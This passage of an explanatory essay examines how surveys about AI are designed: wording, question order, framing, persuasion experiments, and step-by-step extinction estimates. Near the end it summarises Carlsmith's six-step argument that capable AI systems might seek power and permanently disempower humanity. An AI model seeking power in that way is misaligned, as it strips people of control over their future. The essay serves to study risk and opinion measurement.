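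The results on banning such systems are harder to reconcile. In 2023, the AIMS survey found that 69% of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI. In 2024, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Some of this gap may arise because the 2024 survey let people say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, or that they didn't know, and 28% did so. Excluding those respondents, support for a ban would be about 43%, still far below 69%. "Sentient AI" may also sound more like a threat from a film than "AI systems with subjective experience" does, but the surveys differed in their samples, dates and surrounding questions too.

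Dreksler and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on what people assume when a question leaves something out. Respondents imagined working for a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience. One group read only this, another also read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and a third read that it had no such safeguards.

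| Support for the project | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not mentioned | 42% | 54% |
| Company has safeguards | 48% | 56% |
| Company has no safeguards | 21% | 22% |

Average support did not differ significantly between the question that didn't mention safeguards and the one that said the company had them. Many people may have assumed that a company would take precautions, or may not have thought about painful experiences until the question raised them. Lower support for a project without safeguards isn't a distortion, because it is reasonable to object more strongly to a project that does nothing to prevent suffering. But a pollster who doesn't mention safeguards might report majority support among AI researchers, when only about a fifth would support the project if they knew it had none.

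### A model set of questions

A better questionnaire would ask separately about the system, the capacity, how likely it is and how much of it there is. It could begin by telling a random half of respondents to think about the version of ChatGPT that anyone can use today, with the model's name and the date. The other half would think about every AI system that exists today, including those that companies have not released. For the first half, the questions might read:

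1. Can this system tell what is in a photograph?
2. What is the probability that this system has any experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be this system?
3. What is the probability that this system can feel anything good or bad, such as pleasure or pain?
4. Suppose that it does have experiences. Would they be much simpler than a person's, somewhat simpler, about as rich, or richer?
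5. What did you imagine when you answered question 2?

The first question lets people say that the system detects things before they consider whether it experiences them. It might also influence the later answers, so a random half of respondents should skip it. Question 4 is included because a single rating can't distinguish a small chance of rich experience from near certainty of very faint experience. The last question would show which respondents were thinking about intelligence, or about a robot from a film.

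Questions 2 and 3 need a separate box for "I have no idea" and a way to give probabilities far below 1%. Feeling pleasure or pain is a kind of experience, so the answer to question 3 shouldn't be higher than the answer to question 2. If someone gives 10% for experience and 30% for pleasure or pain, the software should show both answers and prompt them to change one.

To test the effect of the words, question 2 could randomly assign respondents to one of three versions, asking whether the system "is conscious", "is sentient" or "has subjective experience". All three would give the same definition, so any difference in the answers beyond chance would come from the word. With 1,200 respondents, 400 people would see each word and 600 would see each description of the system. If about 20% of people gave a probability above 50%, a difference would need to be about 6 percentage points between two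 words, or about 5 between the two descriptions, to be distinguishable from chance.

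## Ordering the questions

The answers to well-worded questions can still depend on which one comes first. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was "honest and trustworthy" and whether his vice president, Al Gore, was. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. When the question about a man came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 68% about Gore. When it came second, 57% said yes about Clinton and 60% about Gore, so the gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3.

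### How an earlier question changes a later answer

An earlier question can bring to mind considerations that people use in answering the next one. In a December 2008 poll, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. According to *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, the figure was 88% among people who had just said whether they approved of George W. Bush's performance as president. The Bush question presumably led people to judge the country partly by its president.

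An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives an example from March 1995, when Gallup asked whether the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were honest. Among people who answered yes or no, 48% said Gingrich was honest when his name came first and 41% when it came second. For Dole, the figures were 69% and 71%. Gingrich may have looked worse beside Dole, whom more people considered honest. This is weak evidence, though, because chance would produce a drop as large as Gingrich's about one time in twenty, and Dole's rise could easily be chance.

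People also try to be consistent. In 1996 Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people, and how many black people dislike white people. For each question, the share answering "many" or "almost all" was 10 to 12 percentage points higher when that question came second. Someone who has just said that one group dislikes the other may feel it is only fair to say the same about the other group.

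*Assimilation* is a shift in the later answer towards the earlier one, as with Clinton and Gore. *Contrast* is a shift away from it, as with Gingrich and Dole. These terms describe the direction of a shift without explaining it. People may have answered more similarly about Clinton and Gore because they saw them as similar, or because they felt awkward about trusting only one. It is hard to predict which pairs will produce assimilation and which contrast, so a designer can't simply correct for the expected effect.

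Many pairs of questions have no noticeable influence on each other. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) reports that in a Facebook survey with randomly ordered questions, about 10% of possible pairs showed any order effect, and the effects were small. *The Science of Asking Questions* suggests that order may have less influence when people read the questions themselves than when an interviewer reads them aloud.

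### Why the influence can run one way

The questions about Clinton and Gore each affected answers to the other, but in the trolley cases the effect is mostly of Push on Switch. A wish to be consistent can't explain this by itself, because it should affect answers in both orders.

On the psychologist Joshua Greene's *dual-process* account, the pattern arises because Push triggers an automatic feeling of aversion that lingers while people judge Switch. If Switch comes first, people calmly compare the number of deaths, but they still feel the aversion when they reach Push.

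Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, propose a causal-model theory instead. In Switch, pulling the lever has two separate results: several people live and one person dies. People can focus on either result, but normally focus on the rescue. In Push, the push kills the man and his death saves the others, so the only path from the push to the rescue runs through the death. After judging Push, people have the path from action to death in mind, and they can find the same path in Switch. After judging Switch, they have a path from action to rescue in mind, but Push has no such path that avoids the death.

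Wiegmann and Waldmann compare this to an ambiguous drawing of a fork. Most people see four prongs, but they see three if they have just looked at a similar drawing that clearly has three. The theory predicts an order effect only if people can find the same path in the later case and normally judge the two cases quite differently.

One test used a reversed version of Push, in which pushing people off the track saves them but the train then kills someone further along. This case is also a single chain, but the rescue comes before the death. Neither case affected the other, as the theory implies. An aversion to pushing that carried over from one case to the next should have produced an effect.

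In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) tried to separate the two accounts by making the cases less emotional. In one pair of cases, five teacups are about to be broken. In the first case, the threat is a toy train, and someone can save the cups by diverting it towards a single cup. In the second, it is a toy truck, and someone can save them by throwing a cup at it.

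| Sacrifice in the case paired with Switch | Judgment | Participants | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a person | Should he do it? | 162 | Switch less acceptable after Push; Push unchanged |
| Dropping a person through a remote trapdoor | Should he do it? | 168 | Smaller gap between the cases, but no clear shift in either one |
| Throwing a teacup | Does it break a household rule? | 333 | None |
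| Throwing a teacup | Should he do it? | 311 | Each case moved towards the other |
| Pushing a person | Should he do it, or does it break the rule against killing? | 310 | Switch judged more harshly after Push, less clearly for the rule |

Mihailov and colleagues conclude that the results mostly support the causal-model theory, but the evidence seems more mixed than that. The teacup cases have the same causal structure as the originals, so the theory implied that only Switch would shift. But neither case shifted in one experiment, and both shifted in the other. The dual-process account fits the results no better, since it implied no effect in either experiment. The trapdoor result fits both accounts, because dropping a man to his death is also upsetting, though less so than pushing him. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that people may pay less attention to causal paths when only objects are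 at stake, and they admit that the two-way effect is a puzzle.

"One-sided" may also be too strong. In the much larger 2015 study of philosophers and other academics, participants rated Push slightly less bad when it came after Switch (5.2 instead of 5.5 on a seven-point scale). An experiment with 162 people could easily miss a shift that small.

If a survey can have only one order, it is safer to start with the question people have less firm opinions about. For example, most people probably have a clearer view of torturing a sentient AI for fun than of deleting one to save money. Asking about torture first might make deletion seem worse, but asking about deletion first would probably do little to make torture seem more acceptable. Nobody seems to have tested this pair.

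### What counterbalancing does

Counterbalancing reveals an order effect but doesn't remove it. In the 2015 study, Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 was neutral and lower ratings meant approval. The pooled average of 3.7 looks like mild approval, but people who read Switch first approved more strongly, and people who read it second leaned towards disapproval.

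Pooling can also distort the difference between two cases. Counting only the case each person read first, Push was rated 2.3 points worse than Switch (5.5 against 3.2). In the pooled figures, the difference was about 1.65 points (5.35 against 3.7). Showing each order to half the sample treats the two cases equally, but assimilation still brings their ratings closer together.

Only the answers people give to the case they see first are unaffected by the other case. These answers are therefore the best headline figures for what people think of each case on its own, and a report can show the second-position answers beside them. The first-position figures are less precise because they come from only part of the sample. With two questions, half the sample answers each one first, and with ten questions only a tenth does. A ten-question survey of 1,000 people would have about 100 first-position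 answers per question, and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points instead of the 3 for the full sample.

Answers to a question are not always most useful when it is asked first. A voter who will have to choose between two policies should probably consider both before rating either, so the answers about whichever policy comes second may be closer to what the researcher wants to know.

Ten questions can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers often keep related questions together in blocks and shuffle the blocks. Dreksler and colleagues shuffled four blocks in their survey on subjective experience in AI. The blocks covered forecasts, how anyone could tell whether an AI had experiences, the moral consequences, and how companies and governments should act. Four blocks have only 24 possible orders, and each block came first for about a quarter of respondents.

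The published forecasts therefore combine answers from people who had just read the definition of subjective experience with answers from people who had already been asked about AI rights and regulation. Because the order was random, a researcher with the data can compare these groups. The effect of the questions about eight mental capacities cannot be tested this way, because everyone answered them before any of the blocks. If thinking about whether AI would ever have emotions made people more sceptical that it would have experiences, it did so across the whole sample.

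Such comparisons are possible only if the survey software saves the order each respondent saw. Pew Research Center's (2025) questionnaire for its survey of the US public and AI experts includes an instruction to do this. It also randomises the items in a list about AI's impact over the next 20 years and reverses the answer scale for some respondents.

### The question-order equality

Wang and Busemeyer found a surprising regularity in how order affects pairs of yes-or-no questions. Suppose some people answer question A and then B, and others answer B and then A. Let p(AyBn) be the share of the A-first group who say yes to A and then no to B, and so on. The *question-order equality* is:

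p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

In other words, the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders, even if the share saying yes to each question changes. The share who give the same answer to both questions is therefore also the same in both orders, and *The Quantum Question Equality* writes the formula in this form.

In this invented example, one question is whether AI is a serious threat to humanity, and the other is whether governments should slow its development. The figures are per 100 people in each group.

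| Answers (invented) | Threat question first | Slowdown question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 35 | 45 |
| Yes to threat, no to slowdown | 15 | 10 |
| No to threat, yes to slowdown | 20 | 25 |
| No to both | 30 | 20 |

Order has a large effect here. Support for a slowdown is 70% when that question comes first and 55% when it comes second, while belief in a threat is 50% when that question comes first and 55% when it comes second. But in each group, 35 people say yes to one question and no to the other (15 + 20 and 10 + 25), so the equality holds.

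The equality comes from quantum probability, the mathematics physicists use for measurements whose results depend on their order. In its simplest version, an arrow represents a person's state of mind, and each possible answer is a direction. The closer the arrow points to a direction, the more likely that answer is. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that direction, where it stays until the next question. If the "yes" directions for the two questions are at an angle θ, the chance of giving different answers is sin²θ. The angle is the same whichever question comes first, so the chance is also the same. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality also holds in more complex versions of the model.

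In the Clinton and Gore poll, the share of people who answered the two questions differently was nearly equal in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested for this equality in 70 national surveys. According to Inside Science, 66 were by Pew and four by Gallup, and the equality held whenever one question came directly after the other.

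The equality failed, as the researchers had expected, in a Gallup poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share of respondents who gave different answers for the two players was 34% in one question order and 19% in the other. The equality applies only if nothing except the earlier answer changes how people approach the later question, but Gallup had described each player's offence just before asking about him.

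This is impressive for a formula with no adjustable numbers, but the equality also holds when order makes no difference, so only those of the 70 surveys with a clear order effect test it. In *Perceptions of document relevance*, four of five search topics showed an order effect, and two of those four didn't satisfy the equality, though the samples were small. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, discuss another problem. People who answer A, then B, then A again tend to repeat their first answer to A, and the simple model can't produce both this and an order effect.

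Survey designers can use the equality as a check. If it clearly fails, something other than the earlier answer probably changed between the questions, such as added background information. With 500 people in each order and about 35% giving different answers to the two questions, a gap of more than 6 points between the orders would be a warning sign. But the equality can't show which order gives the better answer. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* argues that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away" because they reflect how judgment works. Even if that is right, readers of a poll need to know that support for a slowdown was 70% in one order and 55% in the other.

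### Order in surveys about AI

Few experiments have directly tested the effects of question order in surveys about AI, and none seems to have compared forecasts of extinction given before and after questions about AI minds. Some surveys randomise the order of their topics. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, with the three topics in random order.

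The random order allowed a fair comparison of the three subjects. People favoured government over company authority in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace. If the workplace block had always come first, nobody could have told whether the difference came from the subject or from its position.

Most decisions about question order, such as whether to ask about specific risks before asking about AI in general, have to rely on inference from research on other subjects. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, in which answers about the state's economy changed when they followed a similar question about the local economy. Someone who has just rated the local economy may take "the state" to mean the rest of the state. Similarly, someone who has just answered questions about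 AI and jobs might leave jobs out when judging AI's overall effect, or might think of little else. Asking the general question first avoids both problems.

With forecasts, however, asking about the parts first may improve the answer. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about particular occupations before asking about full automation of labor, and thinking about the hardest job to automate was relevant to the second question. A random half of respondents should still get the general question first, to show how much considering the parts first changes the answer.

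### Minds before rights

Surveys about AI minds often go on to ask how people should treat AI, and answering the questions about minds first could raise or lower support for protecting AI. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, people expressed much more moral concern when a statement mentioned *sentient* AI, so a question that brings sentience to mind might increase support. But someone who has just put the chance that AI has experiences at 1% may feel it would be inconsistent to support protecting it. If both reactions are common, they may cancel out in the average, so the spread of the answers matters here too.

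Existing studies often can't test this because they use only one order. In an experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants rated the mind, autonomy and sentience of an imaginary AI called Corion before answering questions about its moral treatment, the harm it might do and whether to ban advanced AI. The order varied only within each set of questions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* likewise describes an experiment in which everyone rated a robot's mind before judging its moral decisions.

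Banks comes closer to a test in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*. She had 422 people read a statement that a robot either had or lacked one quality, such as a mind or trustworthiness. They then watched a video of the robot and rated its mind, morality, capacity for pain and trustworthiness. Positive statements led to higher ratings overall than negative ones, and which quality the statement described made no clear difference.

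In another experiment, 400 people saw either a magazine cover about good and decent robots or one about a celebrity. The robot cover raised a robot's combined rating only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale. Banks repeated the experiment with 42 students, who met either the robot or a human in person. The cover made no detectable difference to the ratings across the two groups, but with so few people, even a shift several times as large as the first experiment's could have gone unnoticed.

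These experiments show that judgments about a robot's mind and morality can move together. But telling people that a robot has no real intelligence gives them new information, so it may influence them more than a question would. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), people judged 25 scenarios and answered detailed questions about each, such as how the action would affect others. Answering those questions before the moral judgment rather than after made no detectable difference in any scenario. The researchers suspect that people had already considered these points when judging the scenarios. That seems less likely with AI minds, which many respondents may never have thought about.

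In a simple, direct test, half the sample would estimate the probability that an AI system has experiences and then say whether it deserves legal protection. The other half would answer in the opposite order. With 1,000 people, a difference between the groups of about 6 percentage points in support for protection would be distinguishable from chance.

Testing question order on language models that imitate respondents would be cheaper than testing it on people, but the models' order effects may not match people's. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports a housing experiment in which the order of questions about nearby and distant developments shifted the answers of all four models in the main comparison but had no detectable effect on people.

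### Open questions before lists

A list of possible answers suggests answers to people, so an open question has to come before it. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the answers with those from a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

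| Cause | Written in without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI was almost twice as common an answer when it was on the list, even though people chose only about two causes from the list on average, while nearly everyone asked to write in causes gave three. Nuclear war was also a more common answer when it was listed, but many people in the write-in poll had simply written "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. They suggest that some people find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, and that others think of it but worry about looking silly. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

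Unprompted mentions help track whether an idea is spreading. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, has asked a similar open question in four US surveys of about 300 people. AI appeared in 7% of people's answers in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The last increase is larger than chance would normally produce. But a reader of the results pointed out that the 24% doesn't include people who know about AI risk but consider three other risks more likely.

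Naming AI in the question produces much higher figures. In a University of Massachusetts poll, reported in ExpertFile's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that AI will threaten the future of humanity. A threat to humanity's future is broader than extinction, and people didn't have to rank AI against other dangers. The open question measures how many people already think of AI as a leading cause of extinction, while the direct question measures how many agree that it is a threat when a pollster suggests it. Opposing campaigners could each make a truthful claim by citing only one result, since most Americans call AI a threat to humanity when asked directly but three-quarters don't mention it when asked the open question.

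### A workable order

A survey covering all these subjects could use this order:

1. Ask a random half of respondents the open question about causes of extinction, before anything in the survey mentions AI.
2. Ask everyone the general question about AI's overall effect.
3. Present three blocks, on catastrophic risks, AI minds and the treatment of AI, in random order.
4. Within each block, put the general question before the specific ones and shuffle the specific ones.
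5. Leave any list of possible extinction causes until the end.

With 1,200 respondents, about 400 would see each block first, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points for those answers. Skipping the open question for half the sample would show whether thinking about extinction makes people gloomier about AI in general. The list would follow many questions about AI, so it couldn't show how many people would choose AI from it without those questions first. Measuring that would need a separate group who see the list first.

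## Introductions, arguments and quizzes that come before the answer

Many questionnaires open with a definition, a news story or a list of arguments, and most online quizzes about AI teach people something before asking what they think. Some of this is unavoidable, because a person who has never heard the word "superintelligence" can't say how dangerous a superintelligence would be until somebody explains what it is.

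An introduction *informs* people if it explains the question or gives them relevant facts, including facts that point in different directions. It *steers* them if it shifts their answers through omissions, tone or hints about the answer the researcher wants. Campaigners steer on purpose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests on 1,063 people to find out which AI risks would mobilise the public. Risks to jobs and children worked best, and extinction worked worst. A campaign can use that result, but if a pollster opened with the most effective message, the answers would partly reflect the message's effect.

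A changed answer can still be a better one, because people may have learned something. It is more likely to be better if they can say what they learned, and if they still hold the new answer after hearing the other side and a month later. Researchers can check some answers directly. For example, they could show the introduction to a random half of the sample, ask everyone to forecast next year's test scores for AI models, and see which half is more accurate. The experiments described here show whether answers changed, but not whether the new answers were more accurate.

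### Arguments with and without replies

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

In the first poll, counterarguments followed each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The direction reversed when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

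If people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would have occurred only about one time in 80. The rise in the main poll is less certain, since chance would produce a split as uneven as 100 to 75 about one time in 17. AI Impacts also compared polls run one after another, so the polls may have differed in more than the counterarguments.

Neither version was neutral. An argument on its own leaves out what a sceptic would say, and ending with counterarguments gives the sceptic the last word. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, but admitted that this might just reverse the result again. A better test would give everyone the same arguments and randomise which side came last. If both groups gave similar estimates, the order of the arguments would probably not matter much.

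The control among the eleven arguments was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates but third for being compelling. A commenter pointed out that the argument is compelling but isn't about danger. With about 45 people per argument, the rankings are mostly noise, but the rating question was clearly ambiguous.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as the example. Their own initial estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. The 5% may have acted as an anchor, but someone who guesses 25% and then learns that experts say 5% also has a good reason to lower their estimate. To separate these explanations, a researcher could tell some people that AI researchers' median answer was 5% and others that their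 mean was 16%. Both figures come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. If the two groups gave very different estimates, the choice of statistic would be affecting their answers.

AI Impacts also varied how people entered their answers. Those who chose from buttons started with substantially lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look acceptable. People using a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Some changes that look like persuasion in a slider survey may therefore come from imprecise slider placement. Researchers could estimate how many by having a separate group answer twice with nothing to read in between.

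### Longer descriptions

Describing AI risks in more detail made little difference to people's concern in an experiment that Travis M. reports in *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI risks on a scale from 0 to 4. About half read a short definition of each risk, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that giving people more details is unlikely to skew a study's results much.

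That may be too reassuring. Judging by how widely people's answers varied, a difference of less than about 0.18 points would have looked like chance, so the true effect could have been zero or twice what the study measured. Everyone also read at least a short warning about each risk, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

The longer descriptions also pushed in different directions. The one about superintelligence closed with the possible "end of all life on earth". The one about AI suffering opened with "As far as we know, AIs are not conscious", which gives people a reason not to worry. An average over all 16 risks could hide a rise in concern about superintelligence and a fall in concern about AI suffering.

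### Human-like language and how to support a null result

Critics of AI journalism often object to describing a model as something that "thinks" or "decides", because readers may expect too much of it or fear it too much. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 718 of the 815 Americans in their study. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered again. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, and were written with or without anthropomorphic language. For example, one version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

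The version made little or no difference. An ordinary significance test can't support that conclusion by itself, because a high p-value can also result from a study too small to find an effect. Hou and colleagues therefore used *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data would be if the language had no effect with how probable they would be if it had one. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers have to specify how large the effect would typically be if it existed.

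Suppose two studies each measure a difference of exactly zero between two wordings, so the p-value is 1 in both. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 0.05 points in the first study, which is large, and 0.3 in the second, which is small. Suppose also that real effects would follow a bell curve around zero with a typical size of 0.3 points. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then √(1 + (0.3/s)²), where s is the standard error, or about 6 for the large study and 1.4 for the small one.

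Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should be 86% confident that there is no effect after seeing the large study, but only 59% confident after seeing the small one. The small study could easily have missed a real effect of 0.3 points, which the large study would almost certainly have detected.

The large study's factor depends on the assumed effect size. It would fall to about 2.2 if real effects were typically only 0.1 points, because effects that small are hard to distinguish from no effect. Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming effects 50% smaller and 50% larger than they first assumed, and got broadly the same results.

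With both kinds of system combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on only seven, which did not include concern about losing control of AI. The questionnaire also didn't ask whether AI has experiences, so human-like language could still change people's answers about AI minds, where its influence seems most likely.

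The other 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and they became less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

For this part of the study, Hou and colleagues compared people's answers before and after reading, without comparing the changes to those in a control group. The second set of questions about safety testing differed from the first, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. People who read neutral articles answered the same questions, so comparing the two groups' changes would separate the effect of the warnings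 from the effect of the questions.

### A talk between two surveys

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then interviewed him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

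| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Gave a probability of at least 40% | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and each median is the midpoint of a range, so the smallest possible rise from 50% was 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

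The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even before it began, their median answer was ten times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard version also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement about a global priority. The audience's level of concern therefore can't be taken as the public's. The talk might also have shifted the public less, since people who give up an evening to hear an argument may be unusually open to it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results overstate its effect.

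Repeating the questions creates other problems. People can remember their first answers and may stick to them for consistency, or may raise them to show they were listening. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some social pressure, though the survey was anonymous. They interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, but a persuasive talk could make people more confident whether or not it was right.

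Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot weak points in the argument.

Surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it would avoid repeating the questions but would need far more people. If individual estimates vary by about 30 points, two groups of 90 couldn't reliably distinguish a six-point shift from chance. Asking the same people again a month later would be easier and would show whether the change lasted.

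### When the whole survey seems to take a side

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey and declined to take part. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and regretted it because it included questions about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

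If many researchers had skipped the survey for Dietterich's reason, the results would overstate concern. Grace and colleagues' neutral invitation, payments and high completion rate are some evidence that this didn't happen, but 85% of the people they invited never responded. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract more junior people, and she pointed out that this one left out the main AI ethics conferences.

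It is hard to find out what people who don't answer a survey think. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, and three did. All three expected machine intelligence earlier than the average for their group. Their answers give no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three people are too few to represent the rest.

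The questions could also have influenced the people who did answer. The assumption Dietterich disliked doesn't seem to have raised their estimates, since the mean estimate was lower for the question that included it than for the extinction question that left it out. In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

A survey with several questions about extinction implies that the subject deserves attention, and it makes people who would never have raised it estimate how likely it is. Katja Grace replies that it is important to know whether most researchers share the concern, and it is difficult to see how to find out without asking. A survey could measure the effect of this emphasis by having a random half of the sample first answer questions about AI's benefits and present-day harms.

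### Multiplying steps

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Step-by-step questionnaires try to make them do one. The best-known model is Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which considers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

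1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
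6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* says the steps let critics identify which one they reject instead of arguing about a single unexplained number. The steps also show where a disagreement matters. Putting the third step at 80% doubles the total, while raising the last step to 100% adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers using the same steps reached different totals.

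The danger is that the number of steps can determine the result. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or 26%. A respondent who finds every step fairly likely, and writes 80% whatever the step contains, would get these totals:

| Number of steps | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 11 | 9% |

If people were consistent, merging steps would not change the final probability. Two steps at 80% merge into one at 64%, and three steps at 64% give 26%, the same as six at 80%. But few people do this calculation in their heads, and a merged step may sound just as plausible as either of its parts.

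Reversing the question has an even larger effect. Suppose the questionnaire lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and the same respondent again gives each 80%. The probability of survival is now 26%, and the probability of catastrophe 74%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's steps into an interactive model, quotes discussants who thought his structure leans towards optimism. They warned that simply reversing it would lean towards pessimism.

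People may also forget that each step assumes the earlier ones happened. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance on their own, but the second has a 90% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is 45%, but a respondent who forgets the condition will get 25%. The right probability can also depend on how the world reached that step. A commenter on *Map of AI Futures*, an interactive flowchart, gave very different chances of finding a workable way to align AI depending on whether development had been paused first.

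Uncertainty about the steps also compounds. If each of the six probabilities could reasonably be anywhere from 70% to 90%, their product could be anywhere from 12% to 53%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, tried to account for this uncertainty and got a best estimate of 1.6%, using a *geometric mean*, which multiplies numbers together and takes a root. A reader objected, apparently correctly, that this is the wrong way to average probabilities across possible worlds. If there is an even chance that the risk is 10% or 0.1%, the geometric mean is 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5%, halfway between the two.

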